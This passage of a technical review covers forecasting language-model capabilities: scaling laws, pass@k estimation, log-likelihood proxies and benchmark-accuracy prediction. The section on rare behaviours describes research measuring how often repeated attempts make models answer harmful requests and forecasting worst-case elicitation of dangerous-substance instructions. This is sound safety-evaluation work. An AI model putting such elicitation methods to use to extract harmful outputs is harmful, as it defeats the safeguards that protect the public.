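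The instance-level fit needs at least two non-zero scores per question, and the small models have none on the hardest questions. For these questions, Hu and colleagues used the test loss, meaning the loss on the reference answer. They fitted a relation between test loss and pass rate on easier questions, where they had both numbers. They then extended each hard question's loss curve to 2.4 billion parameters and used this relation to convert the predicted loss into a predicted pass rate.

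The method assumes that hard questions follow the relation found on easy ones. The relation also has to be fitted again for each task, since its slope was about 0.22 on HumanEval in series 1 and 0.96 on Date Understanding. Hu and colleagues say they use loss to save computation and wouldn't need it with enough samples. But their forecasts without it had errors of 9% to 21%, and the most accurate results in the table all used it.

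### How far ahead a forecast can reach

A later study, *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025), tested longer forecasts on Pythia, a family of public models whose developers saved checkpoints throughout training. It used 128 problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and 128 from MATH, a set of competition problems. It measured pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem succeeds, averaged over the problems. With $k = 1$, this is the ordinary pass rate.

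They fitted a formula much like OpenAI's, with an extra constant $E_0$ for error that more compute cannot remove:

$$-\log(\text{pass@}k) = E_0 + \frac{C_0}{C^{\alpha}}$$

All three constants can vary with $k$. The target was the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model after 300 billion tokens of training. The researchers first fitted the formula to the checkpoints that took the least compute to train, then added checkpoints that took more and tracked how the forecast changed.

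On GSM8K, the forecasts for one attempt and for 100 attempts became reliable only when the fit included a checkpoint with at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. The forecast for 10,000 attempts needed a checkpoint with at least about a thirtieth. Even then, the error for one attempt levelled off at about 10% of $-\log(\text{pass@}1)$. If the true pass rate were 2%, an error of that size would put the forecast between about 1.4% and 3%.

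The fitted $E_0$ was about 2 for a single attempt, which implies that Pythia's pass rate can't exceed $e^{-2}$, or about 14%, at any amount of compute. Other models have since scored far higher on GSM8K, so this ceiling can't come from the problems themselves. It may reflect Pythia's training data, or the difficulty of fitting three constants to pass rates that are still low. The task scaling law avoids such a ceiling by setting the irreducible loss to zero, but this risks overestimating pass rates because it assumes that every model family would eventually reach 100%.

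The same study fitted a second formula that predicts the pass rate from the likelihood a model gives to the reference solutions. Its constants stayed stable even when the fit used only models with about a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute. But a forecaster would also need the larger model's likelihood, which can't be measured until that model exists. The final forecasts were about as accurate as forecasts based on compute.

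### Accelerated emergence

The law failed on Unnatural In-context Learning, another group of tasks on which Hu and colleagues tested their models. In these eight BIG-Bench tasks, a model has to infer an unusual rule from examples in the prompt. One task requires rewriting 2015-10-22 as !10!22!2015!. Each task had 20 questions with four worked examples.

On five of the eight tasks, the plot of $\log(-\log PU)$ against $\log N$ curved downward instead of following the straight line that the law requires. This concave shape means that $\alpha$, the speed of improvement, increased as models grew. Hu and colleagues call this accelerated emergence. On the other three tasks, one or both of the two smallest models never passed, which left too few points to judge the curve's shape.

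A hypothetical example shows why the bend matters for forecasting. Suppose a model with 0.1 billion parameters passes once in 100,000 tries, and one with 1 billion passes once in 1,000. The straight line predicts a pass rate of about 1.6% at 10 billion parameters. If $-\log PU$ instead shrinks by a factor twice as large over the second step as over the first, the pass rate at 10 billion is about 13%. Two measurements on small models aren't enough to distinguish these cases.

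#### Why multi-step reasoning bends the curve the other way

A common explanation for capability jumps is that a task needs several reasoning steps, all of which must succeed. Hu and colleagues prove that this can't explain accelerated emergence if each step follows the task scaling law. The pass rates of the steps multiply, so their negative logarithms add:

$$\log(-\log PU) = \log\sum_i c_iN^{-\alpha_i}$$

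The second derivative of this curve with respect to $\log N$ is a weighted variance of the exponents $\alpha_i$, with each step weighted by its share of the sum. A variance is never negative, so the curve is either straight or convex. If it is convex, progress slows down, because the steps with high exponents improve quickly at first and the slowest step limits the total later.

The law assumes that all answer tokens have the same exponent and that there is no irreducible loss. The same proof shows that the curve slows in the same way if either assumption is wrong, with irreducible loss acting like a step with an exponent of zero.

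#### Several circuits, or a spread of difficulty

Hu and colleagues propose that a model may contain several circuits, parts of the network that each solve the task in their own way. They borrow the idea from an explanation of grokking in which a circuit that generalises gradually displaces one that memorises. If each circuit follows its own task scaling law and the best one determines the result, then

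$$\log(-\log PU) = \min_i\left(\log c_i - \alpha_i\log N\right)$$

The lowest of several straight lines always forms a concave curve. A circuit with a low exponent may do best in small models until one with a higher exponent overtakes it.

The researchers fitted a smoothed version with two circuits, which matched the scores better than a single line. This is weak evidence, because the two-circuit formula has four adjustable constants, compared with two for the line, and was fitted to at most seven models. The researchers didn't look for the circuits inside the models, and they call their own check of the hypothesis superficial.

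A spread of difficulty could produce the same bend without any change inside the model. Suppose that every question follows the task scaling law with $\alpha = 1$, but the constant $c$ varies between questions according to an exponential distribution with mean $\theta$. The average pass rate is then

$$\frac{1}{1 + \theta/N}$$

When the success rate $PU$ is small, it rises tenfold for each tenfold increase in model size. Going from 0.01% to 0.1% lowers $\log(-\log PU)$ by about 0.29, going from 0.1% to 1% lowers it by 0.41, and the next tenfold increase in size lowers it by 0.65. The curve therefore gets steeper as models grow, even though progress on no single question accelerates.

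Hu and colleagues used only dataset-level fits on these tasks, reasoning that the questions in each task test one skill and so may not vary much in difficulty. This assumption is reasonable for reformatting dates, but separate fits for each question would be a better check.

The authors acknowledge that they fitted the accelerating curves but did not use them to predict a larger model's performance. They also warn that any curve fitted to early progress could fail if a stronger circuit takes over later. PassUntil revealed the early gains on these tasks, but nobody has shown that those gains would have been enough to forecast the rise.

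### Predicting success over many attempts

An evaluator who has tried each question 50 times may also want to forecast how many the same model would solve in 1,000 tries. Extra attempts can make a large difference. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, gave models 32 attempts at each of a set of computer tasks carried out through text commands. Tmax-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, solved 55% of the tasks in OpenThoughts-TBLite on an average single attempt and 84% at least once in 32. The much stronger GLM-5.2 solved 73% and 92%, so a single attempt understated its ability by less.

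For one question with pass rate $p$, the calculation is simple:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

The chance of failing a single question on all $k$ attempts shrinks exponentially as $k$ grows. But researchers had found that for whole tests, $-\log(\text{pass@}k)$ often falls much more slowly, as a power law in $k$. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) showed in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that both can be true if enough questions have very low pass rates.

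After $k$ attempts, most of the unsolved questions are those with pass rates below about $1/k$. If the density of pass rates $p$ near zero is proportional to $p^{b-1}$, the share of questions below $1/k$ is proportional to $k^{-b}$, so the failure rate follows a power law with exponent $b$. The researchers proved that this shape near zero is sufficient for the power law and, under mild conditions, necessary. They found this shape in Pythia's results on 128 MATH problems and in attempts to make several commercial models answer harmful requests. Llama 3 8B was an exception because every harmful prompt worked on it within the sampling budget. It had no group of very hard prompts, so its failure rate fell faster than a power law.

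A small sample therefore gives the worst estimates for the questions that matter most at large $k$. The same study worked around this by fitting a distribution of pass rates to the whole test. The researchers didn't know the pass rates of the questions with no successes, but they knew how many there were, so they chose a distribution that put that share of questions below the lowest rate the sample could detect. On artificial data, this method estimated the exponent with about a tenth of the relative error of a line fitted to the pass@k curve.

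#### Fitting the distribution of difficulty

*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) explains why fitting a line works badly. An evaluator computes pass@1, pass@2 and so on from the same set of attempts, so the points are not independent, and some are noisier than others. A power law may also appear only at large $k$, beyond the range the evaluator has sampled. In the paper's tests, the extended lines often reached pass rates above 100%.

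They model the pass rates with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and fit it directly to the number of successes on each question, which accounts for the noise in the counts. They also make more attempts on hard questions. At each step, they try a question with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties by the fewest attempts. In effect, this runs PassUntil with $r = 1$ across the whole test, then continues to $r = 2$, and so on until the budget runs out.

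In one comparison, the researchers used 10,000 attempts on tests of 100 to 200 questions to make forecasts, then checked them against 10,000 attempts on every question. Their method came closer to the true curves than the older methods did. But with 10,000 attempts per question, they couldn't measure pass rates below about 1 in 10,000, so they couldn't test whether the beta distribution was right below that level.

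#### What a fixed number of attempts leaves unknown

Singh and Singh (2026) prove in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that noise is not the only difficulty. For example, suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each question on test A at every attempt, while on test B it always solves half the questions and never solves the rest. With one attempt per question, it scores about 50% on both tests. With 1,000 attempts, it solves essentially all of test A but still only half of test B. Adding more questions with one attempt each would never reveal this difference, but a second attempt per question would, because the model would then solve about 75% of test A and 50% of test B.

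The counts from $n$ attempts per question give the averages of $p$, $p^2$ and so on up to $p^n$. Calculating pass@k requires the averages of the powers up to $p^k$. When $k$ is larger than $n$, many distributions of difficulty usually fit the same counts exactly but imply different values of pass@k. The proof treats the questions as random draws from a larger population and uses only the overall pattern of counts.

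Singh and Singh examined how large the uncertainty is in practice by taking public records of 10,000 attempts per question and calculating what they could have learned from 16 or 64 attempts. The table gives the share of questions still unsolved after 1,000 attempts. CodeContests is a set of competition programming problems.

| Test and model | Share unsolved, from the full records | Range compatible with 16 attempts | Range compatible with 64 attempts |
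|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama 3 8B | 6.7% | 0.09% to 16.8% | 6.6% to 6.8% |
| MATH, Llama 3 70B | 3.1% | 0.003% to 7.6% | 3.1% to 3.2% |
| GSM8K, Llama 3 70B | 0.21% | 0.21% to 0.48% | 0.21% |
| CodeContests, Llama 3 70B | 71% | 50% to 78% | 71% |

With 16 attempts, the highest possible failure rate on MATH for the 70B model is more than 2,600 times the lowest, but with 64 attempts the two differ by less than 4%. These ranges assume an unlimited supply of similar questions, so a real test of about 130 questions would leave more uncertainty.

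Fitting a beta distribution gives a single estimate instead of a range, but the estimate is accurate only if the distribution has the right shape. On GSM8K, the fitted distribution understated the failure rate after 1,000 attempts by a factor of more than 85. Llama 3 70B solved 126 of the 127 problems more than 20% of the time, but solved the remaining one only 13 times in 10,000. That one problem accounted for all of the failure rate, and a smooth curve fitted to the other 126 gives almost no weight to such an outlier.

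Adding questions gives a more precise estimate of the average success rate on a single attempt, which is enough to detect that a small model sometimes succeeds. A forecaster who wants to fit each question separately or predict pass@k also needs more attempts per question, because these show how difficulty varies across questions.

Even 10,000 attempts may not show whether a problem's pass rate is zero or just very small. In the CodeContests records, the model never solved 87 of the 140 problems. The failure rate after 1,000 attempts is 71% if their pass rates are all zero, but 68% if the evaluator gives each a small positive pass rate, as a standard statistical correction does. PassUntil has the same ambiguity for any question that reaches its limit on draws.

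### Probabilities too small to sample

Developers who want to prevent rare harmful outputs face an extreme version of this problem, because a public model may answer billions of requests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues use a small set of requests to forecast how likely the worst request in a much larger set would be to produce a harmful output. They call a request's chance of producing such an output its elicitation probability.

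Their method uses extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. They convert each elicitation probability $p$ into a score of $-\log(-\log p)$, the same double logarithm as in the task scaling law but with the sign reversed. Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score should fall roughly linearly as that score rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to estimate, for example, the score of the most dangerous request in 100,000 from a sample of 1,000.

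The forecasts for instructions on making dangerous substances used sets of 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the worst case among as many as 90,000. They were within a factor of ten of the true worst case 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were far off. Each forecast relies on a line through ten points, which depends heavily on which requests happen to be in the small set.

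To save compute, in most of these experiments the researchers calculated the probability of one particular harmful sentence instead of sampling answers. This takes a single pass through the model and can measure probabilities far below anything sampling could detect, but it misses other phrasings of the same information. In a smaller experiment, they sampled 100 or 500 answers per request from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched each answer for a keyword. That covers more phrasings, but it uses too few answers to measure the smallest probabilities.

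Jones and colleagues suggest importance sampling as a cheaper way to estimate small probabilities, though they didn't test it. The evaluator draws answers from a changed distribution $q$ in which the target behaviour is common, then corrects for the change. If $\pi(y)$ is the original model's probability of answer $y$, the estimate from $n$ answers is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[y_j\text{ passes}]\,\frac{\pi(y_j)}{q(y_j)}$$

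A passing answer that is 10,000 times more likely under $q$ than under the original model counts as one ten-thousandth of a success. The estimate is correct on average if $q$ can produce every passing answer that the original model can. In practice, $q$ may almost never produce some kinds of passing answer, and the evaluator will then usually underestimate the pass rate with no sign of the error. To avoid this for a capability that small models barely have, the evaluator would have to know in advance what passing answers look like.

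## Tracking the log-likelihood of correct tokens

An evaluator who has a reference answer doesn't need to draw samples to calculate a model's probability of writing that answer, even if the probability is one in a billion. This calculation can reveal gains far too small for PassUntil to detect, but only gains in the probability of that particular answer.

### How the measurement works

The evaluator joins the question and the reference answer into one text and runs it through the model once. At every position, the model outputs a probability for each possible next token. The evaluator reads off the probability of the token that actually comes next in the answer, takes its logarithm, and adds up the results. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, write the sum in essentially this form:

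$$\ell = \sum_j \log P(a^j \mid x, a^{<j})$$

Here $x$ is the question, $a^j$ is the $j$-th token of the answer, and $a^{<j}$ is the answer tokens before it. The model predicts each token given the correct tokens before it, even if it would have written different ones. The sum is still the logarithm of the probability that the model would write the whole answer.

Suppose a tokenizer splits the answer 1053 into "10", "5" and "3", and three models of increasing size give those tokens the following probabilities:

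| Model | "10" | "5" | "3" | Whole answer | Log-likelihood | Average per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.000001 | −13.8 | −4.6 |
| Medium | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | −9.2 | −3.1 |
| Large | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.648 | −0.43 | −0.14 |

If the evaluator takes each model's most likely output, the small and medium models will almost certainly both score zero. Even 100,000 samples from the small model would have only about a 10% chance of including a correct answer. But the medium model is a hundred times as likely as the small one to write 1053, so its log-likelihood for that answer is 4.6 higher. The log-likelihoods of the individual tokens also show that the medium model is better at the first two tokens and no better at the last.

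The reference answer should include the token that ends the output. Without it, the sum also covers outputs that start correctly and then go wrong, such as 10537.

Qian and colleagues tested how useful such scores are during training. They used 80 tasks to evaluate checkpoints of 26 models, each with 2 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens of Norwegian, Finnish, French or Spanish. They judged a scoring method by whether its scores rose steadily through training, were clearly above chance, and ranked the models consistently from one checkpoint to the next. For these small models, the probability of the correct answer met the criteria better than accuracy did. On three models with at least 7 billion parameters, accuracy became more competitive. The criteria don't test whether a score accurately forecasts later accuracy.

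The choice of tokens to score also matters. If a prompt lists four options, the evaluator can score the letter of the correct one, but then the model has to understand the lettering as well as the question. Qian and colleagues got a better signal from small models by leaving the options out of the prompt and scoring the full text of the answer. (Converting these likelihoods into multiple-choice accuracy is harder, because accuracy also depends on the wrong options.)

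### What the number misses

A model can get better at a task while the log-likelihood of the reference answer falls. If it moves probability from the reference answer "1053" to "The answer is 1053", the log-likelihood falls, but the pass rate stays the same under a checker that accepts both. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) notes that token probabilities suit single-token answers, such as a multiple-choice letter, but not explanations. Even when the answer is one token, the model may comment before giving it.

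Several token sequences can also spell the same answer, and evaluators normally score only the one the tokenizer produces. The probability of the unscored sequences is often small, but comparing models that use different tokenizers causes a larger problem. *Beyond Metrics* (2024) explains that two models can give every text the same likelihood and still have different average log-likelihoods per token. If both give an answer a log-likelihood of −6, a model that splits it into two tokens averages −3, while one that splits it into three averages −2.

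Dividing by the length of the text in bytes avoids this. *TokEval* (2026), a suite for comparing tokenizers, uses bits per byte:

$$\text{BPB} = \frac{-\ell}{B \ln 2}$$

$B$ is the number of bytes, and dividing by $\ln 2$ converts natural logarithms to bits. The answer 1053 takes four bytes, so the medium model in the table scores about 3.3 bits per byte, where lower is better.

Answer length can also bias comparisons within a single model. Every extra token lowers the summed log-likelihood, so a long correct answer can score below a short wrong one. Averaging reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025) found that likelihood was still correlated with length after dividing by the number of tokens or bytes. Another correction subtracts the log-likelihood the answer would have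 without the question, so that an answer doesn't score higher just because it is a common phrase. Forecasters need these corrections less when they track the same answers across models with the same tokenizer, because the lengths don't change.

Reasoning is a more serious blind spot. If a model writes out its working $r$ before giving the answer $a$, its chance of success is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, r)$$

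Scoring the answer immediately after the question leaves out the working, so a model that needs ten lines of algebra to solve a problem may assign almost no probability to the correct answer.

The evaluator could score a complete reference solution instead, but that measures the probability of one wording. If a solution has 500 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.7, the probability of the whole text is below 1 in $10^{77}$, even though the same model might solve the problem on most attempts in its own words. For long solutions, the log-likelihood is therefore useful only for comparisons, and even those may reflect style as much as skill.

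### Smooth averages made of local steps

Forecasters who extend a trend in log-likelihood usually assume that the trend is smooth. In their task scaling law, for example, Hu and colleagues assume that the loss on each answer token follows the same kind of power law as the average loss. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* that the loss on individual tokens usually follows a different pattern.

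They tracked single tokens in held-out text, each with the words before it, across more than 110 training runs. Different experiments varied the training step, the amount of data and the size of the model:

| What varied | Models | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Training step | One model with 1.5 billion parameters | 300 billion |
| Amount of data | 50 runs with 290 million parameters | 1 to 35 billion |
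| Model size | 60 runs with about 400 million to 6 billion parameters | 10 billion |

So the 6-billion-parameter model and the 300 billion tokens belong to different experiments.

A typical token's loss stayed on a high plateau, dropped over a short stretch, and settled on a lower plateau. In examples from three runs with different seeds, the same token dropped at about the same time in each. The researchers fitted every token's loss with an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

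$$\ell_i(a) \approx b_i + \frac{\Delta_i}{1 + e^{\lambda_i(a - \tau_i)}}$$

In this formula, $\ell_i$ is the loss on token $i$, not a log-likelihood, $b_i$ is the lower plateau, and $a$ is the position along the axis (training step, data or model size). The token's learning time $\tau_i$ is the midpoint of the drop, $\Delta_i$ is its size, and $\lambda_i$ is its sharpness. The middle 80% of the drop spans about $4.4/\lambda_i$ along the axis.

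#### Rebuilding the smooth curve

Each token's loss falls fastest at its learning time and hardly at all far from it, so its rate of decline forms a pulse. Wang and colleagues lined up the pulses at their midpoints and averaged them into one shared shape, $g$. They also recorded the distribution of learning times, $p(\tau)$. If all tokens have roughly the same pulse, the average loss $L$ should fall at the rate

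$$-\frac{dL}{da} \approx \int p(\tau)\,g(a-\tau)\,d\tau$$

The average falls quickly when many tokens are near their learning times and slowly when few are. The models learned many tokens early and fewer and fewer later, in a pattern close to a power law. Combining those times with the shared pulse gave a curve that closely matched the measured rate of decline along all three axes. For the main runs, the evidence is a visual match on charts, but in four checks on models with 19 million parameters, the reconstruction had an $R^2$ of 0.955 to 0.988 (1 would be a perfect fit).

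The average pulse had almost the same shape for seven kinds of text, including code, mathematics and general web pages, but on average the models learned books, papers and web pages first and code last. The models also learned rare tokens later than common ones, and tokens that depended on distant context later than those predictable from the last few words.

Wang and colleagues also used the learning times to change training. Starting at step 2,000, they gave a 290-million-parameter model more text whose tokens an earlier run had learned between steps 2,000 and 3,800. Validation loss then fell 11% faster. This result is better evidence than the curve fits alone that the learning times are meaningful, because a sigmoid can fit a gradual decline as well as a steep one.

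The word "step" may also suggest too large a change. The median drop was 0.815, which makes a token about 2.3 times as likely as before. Many of these events are only modest improvements in a guess.

#### What a smooth average can hide

A smooth average loss does not show that each skill improves smoothly. As with the three-digit sums, a sudden drop in loss on a few tokens barely moves the average. Thousands of such drops at widely scattered times would average out to a smooth decline, even if the loss on no token fell gradually.

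A skill need not appear suddenly. A task's answers contain many tokens, and if the model learns them at widely different times, the loss on the task will fall gradually. If all the tokens depend on one missing ability, their losses may drop together, and the task loss will then fall suddenly. A forecaster therefore needs to know how close together in training the model learns the task's tokens, and can't infer this from the general pretraining loss.

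### Scoring a model along an expert's solution

A plain log-likelihood weights every token of a solution equally, although most models can predict the commas and common words. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy et al., 2026) looks for better summaries of the same predictions. The researchers ran written solutions through each model and measured its predictions on the last 1,000 tokens. The method accepts solutions from human experts, but in the experiments strong language models wrote them, and the researchers kept solutions with wrong answers.

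At each token $t$, they calculated ten measures $m_t$ and combined each one with eight sets of weights $w_t$, giving 80 proxy metrics of the form

$$\Phi = \frac{\sum_t w_t m_t}{\sum_t w_t}$$

They flipped the sign where necessary so that a higher value always meant a better model. Suppose the model gives the expert's token a probability of 0.2, ranking it third, and gives the top-ranked token 0.5. The loss is 1.61, top-1 accuracy is 0, and top-3 accuracy is 1. The margin, which is the gap in probability between the top-ranked token and the expert's token, is 0.3. Other measures include the token's rank and the entropy, or spread, of the model's predictions. The weights can emphasise, for instance, rare tokens or places where the model is uncertain.

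#### Ranking different models

In their first experiment, Patel and colleagues ranked 18 reasoning models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, on six hard tests of mathematics, science, programming and professional knowledge. They chose their proxies using four tests and checked the rankings on the other two, repeating this for every possible split. They measured agreement by rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

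Loss on general web text had an average correlation of 0.36 with the real ranking. The best single proxy reached 0.54, a combination of three reached 0.78, and a linear formula using all 80 reached 0.81. The procedure chose top-1 accuracy with extra weight on rare tokens more often than any other single proxy.

Plain log-likelihood predicted accuracy poorly on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Loss on the expert solutions had an absolute correlation of only 0.27 with accuracy, compared with 0.52 for loss on web text. Differences in writing style between model families may be part of the reason. Log-likelihood could still work well within one family, where the training data and style vary less.

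The 0.81 figure comes from tests the proxy had not seen, but it includes models used to fit the proxy. The researchers fitted each formula on a random 60% of the models, then measured how well it ranked all 18. Twelve of the 18 were built on Qwen models, as was one of the three experts, so some of the agreement may reflect a shared style.

#### Choosing training data with tiny models

In the second experiment, Patel and colleagues used small models to predict which of 25 collections of training text would produce the best model with 1 billion parameters. The best proxy ranked more than 85% of pairs of collections correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, using models trained with about a hundred-thousandth of the larger model's compute. Ranking the collections by the small models' benchmark scores took over a tenth of the larger model's compute to be as accurate.

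This proxy was the share of tokens for which the expert's choice was among the model's top five, with extra weight on common tokens. It was the best of 80 proxies on this comparison, so it would probably do somewhat worse on a new one.

#### Forecasting later in training

The third experiment comes closest to forecasting a capability. The researchers used checkpoints from the first 80,000 training steps of OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to fit curves that predict benchmark accuracy from a proxy, from loss on web text, or from training compute. They then tested the curves at step 1.4 million, about 18 times as far into training. The table gives the errors in percentage points for four of the ten multiple-choice tests and the average across all ten.

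| Test | Best proxy | Loss on web text | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.3 | 9.4 | 10.5 |
| MMLU | 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| ARC Easy | 4.9 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 6.9 | 8.6 | 0.0 |
| Average of ten tests | 2.4 | 5.9 | 5.5 |

The proxy's average error was less than half that of either alternative, but it was the most accurate on only five of the ten tests. Patel and colleagues call it comparable on the other five, which is hard to reconcile with its results on ARC Easy and OpenBookQA. The proxy also had an advantage because the researchers chose it from the library separately for each test, based on how well it extrapolated within the early checkpoints, while loss and compute each had only one version.

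This also seems to be only half of a forecast, because the curve only converts a proxy value into an accuracy. The researchers appear to have measured that value at the final checkpoint, but a developer at step 80,000 would have to predict it. In a separate test on the six hard benchmarks, they extrapolated the proxies from step 350,000 to step 1.3 million, with an average error of 3% of the proxy's range. They have not shown that the two stages work together over the longer distance, or that the method can forecast accuracy on hard reasoning tests, where a capability jump would matter most.

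### When the warning comes early

Log-likelihood gives the longest warning when the loss on the correct answer follows a power law, because even very small models then show the trend. It gave some warning on the six BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues examined, where the loss improved before the ordinary scores did.

An early rise in log-likelihood can mislead, though, if the model is only learning what answers look like. Suppose every answer is one of 23 number tokens in a vocabulary of 50,000. A model that guesses evenly over the whole vocabulary gives the right answer a log-likelihood of −10.8. If it learns only that the answer is one of those 23 tokens, the log-likelihood rises to −3.1, more than two thirds of the way to a perfect score of 0, without any arithmetic. To check for this, an evaluator can also score wrong answers of the same form. When the model is asked to add 556 and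 497, for example, if the wrong answer 1047 becomes more likely together with the correct answer 1053, the model has not yet learned to do the sum.

Wang and colleagues trained a small transformer on arithmetic expressions of ten different lengths that combined addition, subtraction and multiplication, with answers taken modulo 23. For most expressions, the loss stayed near the level of guessing, then fell close to zero within a limited stretch of training. Each answer was a single token, so the model could not get some digits right before others, and the log-likelihood rose only as the capability appeared. Work on Pythia models has found similarly abrupt jumps in the probability of correct tokens.

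The sigmoid gives a rough idea of how much warning is possible in such cases. Well before the learning time, the loss has fallen by about $\Delta e^{\lambda(a-\tau)}$. If the evaluator can detect a fall of $\varepsilon$, the first sign appears at

$$a \approx \tau - \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon}$$

Measuring the loss ten times as precisely makes the drop detectable $2.3/\lambda$ earlier, which is about half the length of the main drop. If the errors on different questions are independent, that precision requires about 100 times as many questions. Real losses may not follow the sigmoid exactly this far from the midpoint, but if the drop is sharp, measuring the same answers more precisely gives little extra warning.

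Easier versions of the task may help more. In the arithmetic experiment, the model learned short expressions before long ones. The order stayed similar when the researchers changed the mix of easy and hard examples, with a correlation of 0.87 between the positions of expressions learned in both runs. A developer who sees a model master three-step problems can reasonably expect it to master four-step problems next. The timing is harder to predict, because changing the mix can speed up or slow down learning as a whole. The order was also least consistent among the expressions the model learned last.

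## Why benchmark accuracy is harder to predict than loss

A developer can forecast the log-likelihood of the correct answer well and still be wrong about multiple-choice accuracy, because accuracy also depends on the probability the model assigns to each wrong option. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2025) traces much of the difficulty to this dependence. It measures how closely the result of each step in calculating a benchmark score tracks training compute.

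### From log-likelihood to accuracy

In the tests they studied, the model doesn't write an answer. The evaluator calculates the probability the model gives to each listed option and treats the most likely one as its choice. For a single question, the calculation starts with the loss on the correct option $c$, which is its log-likelihood with the sign reversed:

$$\mathcal{L}(c) = -\log p^{\text{Vocab}}(c)$$

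The label "Vocab" means that the option competes with everything else the model could write using its whole vocabulary. Undoing the logarithm gives the probability itself:

$$p^{\text{Vocab}}(c) = e^{-\mathcal{L}(c)}$$

Next, the evaluator ignores everything except the listed options and rescales their probabilities so that they add up to 1. The correct option's share is then

$$p^{\text{Choices}}(c) = \frac{p^{\text{Vocab}}(c)}{\sum_i p^{\text{Vocab}}(i)}$$

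where the sum covers all the options, right and wrong. Accuracy depends on which share is largest:

$$\text{Accuracy} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c = \arg\max_i\, p^{\text{Choices}}(i) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The Brier score instead adds up the squared errors of all the shares, so lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \sum_i \left(\mathbf{1}[i = c] - p^{\text{Choices}}(i)\right)^2$$

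Here is the whole calculation for three imaginary models answering the same four-option question. The zeros stand for probabilities too small to matter.

| Model | Probability of correct option | Probabilities of wrong options | Log-likelihood of correct option | Share of correct option | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.02 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | −3.9 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.48 |
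| Medium | 0.04 | 0.06, 0, 0 | −3.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.72 |
| Large | 0.20 | 0.02, 0.02, 0.01 | −1.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.05 |

The log-likelihood improves at every step, but accuracy goes from 1 to 0 and back to 1. The small and medium models both give the correct option a share of 0.4. The small model spreads the other 0.6 evenly, with 0.2 on each wrong option, so it picks the correct one. The medium model puts all 0.6 on one wrong option and picks that instead. With four options, a share above 0.5 guarantees a right answer and a share below 0.25 guarantees a wrong one. In between, the result depends on how the model divides the rest among the wrong options.

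Pretraining loss depends only on the probability the model gives to the token that actually came next, not on how it divides the remaining probability among other tokens.

Rescaling also magnifies forecasting errors. If $\ell_i$ is the log-likelihood of option $i$, the correct option's share can be written as

$$p^{\text{Choices}}(c) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{i \neq c} e^{\ell_i - \ell_c}}$$

so only the differences between log-likelihoods matter. Suppose extra compute raises the correct option's log-likelihood from −10 to −6 and that of the strongest wrong option from −9.5 to −6.5. The correct option has gained 4, but its lead has changed by only 1, from −0.5 to 0.5. A forecaster who predicts both final values to within 0.3 has done well on each and still can't be sure which option will win.

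### How much each step weakens the link with compute

Schaeffer and colleagues tested five families of open models (Pythia, Cerebras-GPT, OLMo, INCITE and LLM360) on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. In some families they compared models of different sizes, and in others they compared checkpoints from the training of one model. For each question, they calculated how strongly each kind of score correlated with training compute within a family. A correlation of 1 means the score rose consistently with compute.

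On ARC Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when scored by log-likelihood. Converting log-likelihoods to probabilities did not change rank correlations, because it keeps the models in the same order. Rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1 across the listed options reduced the proportion of questions above 0.75 to about 40%. Switching from these rescaled probabilities to Brier scores changed little, and switching to accuracy lowered the correlations further.

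Other benchmarks showed the same pattern. The researchers summarised each set of correlations with four statistics, such as the mean and the median, and checked how often the scores fell in the claimed order, with log-likelihood most closely related to compute and accuracy least. The order held in at least 82.4% of cases with Pearson correlation, which measures how close a relation is to a straight line. It held in at least 85.6% with Spearman's rank correlation and at least 90.4% with Kendall's.

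The drop in correlation at the rescaling step is the strongest evidence, because the scores before and after it are both continuous. Part of the later drop, when scores are converted to accuracy, comes from the measure itself, because a score that can only be 0 or 1 can't fully rank eight models. If the seven smaller models get a question wrong and the largest gets it right, the rank correlation with compute is only 0.58, even though the pattern is regular. The individual correlations are also noisy, since each uses 6 to 13 models or checkpoints.

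Schaeffer and colleagues used results from whole model families, including the models trained with the most compute. They acknowledge that they didn't test whether trends fitted to weaker models predict the results of stronger ones. Their evidence shows where the relation with compute weakens, but not how large the resulting forecasting errors would be.

### How wrong options compete

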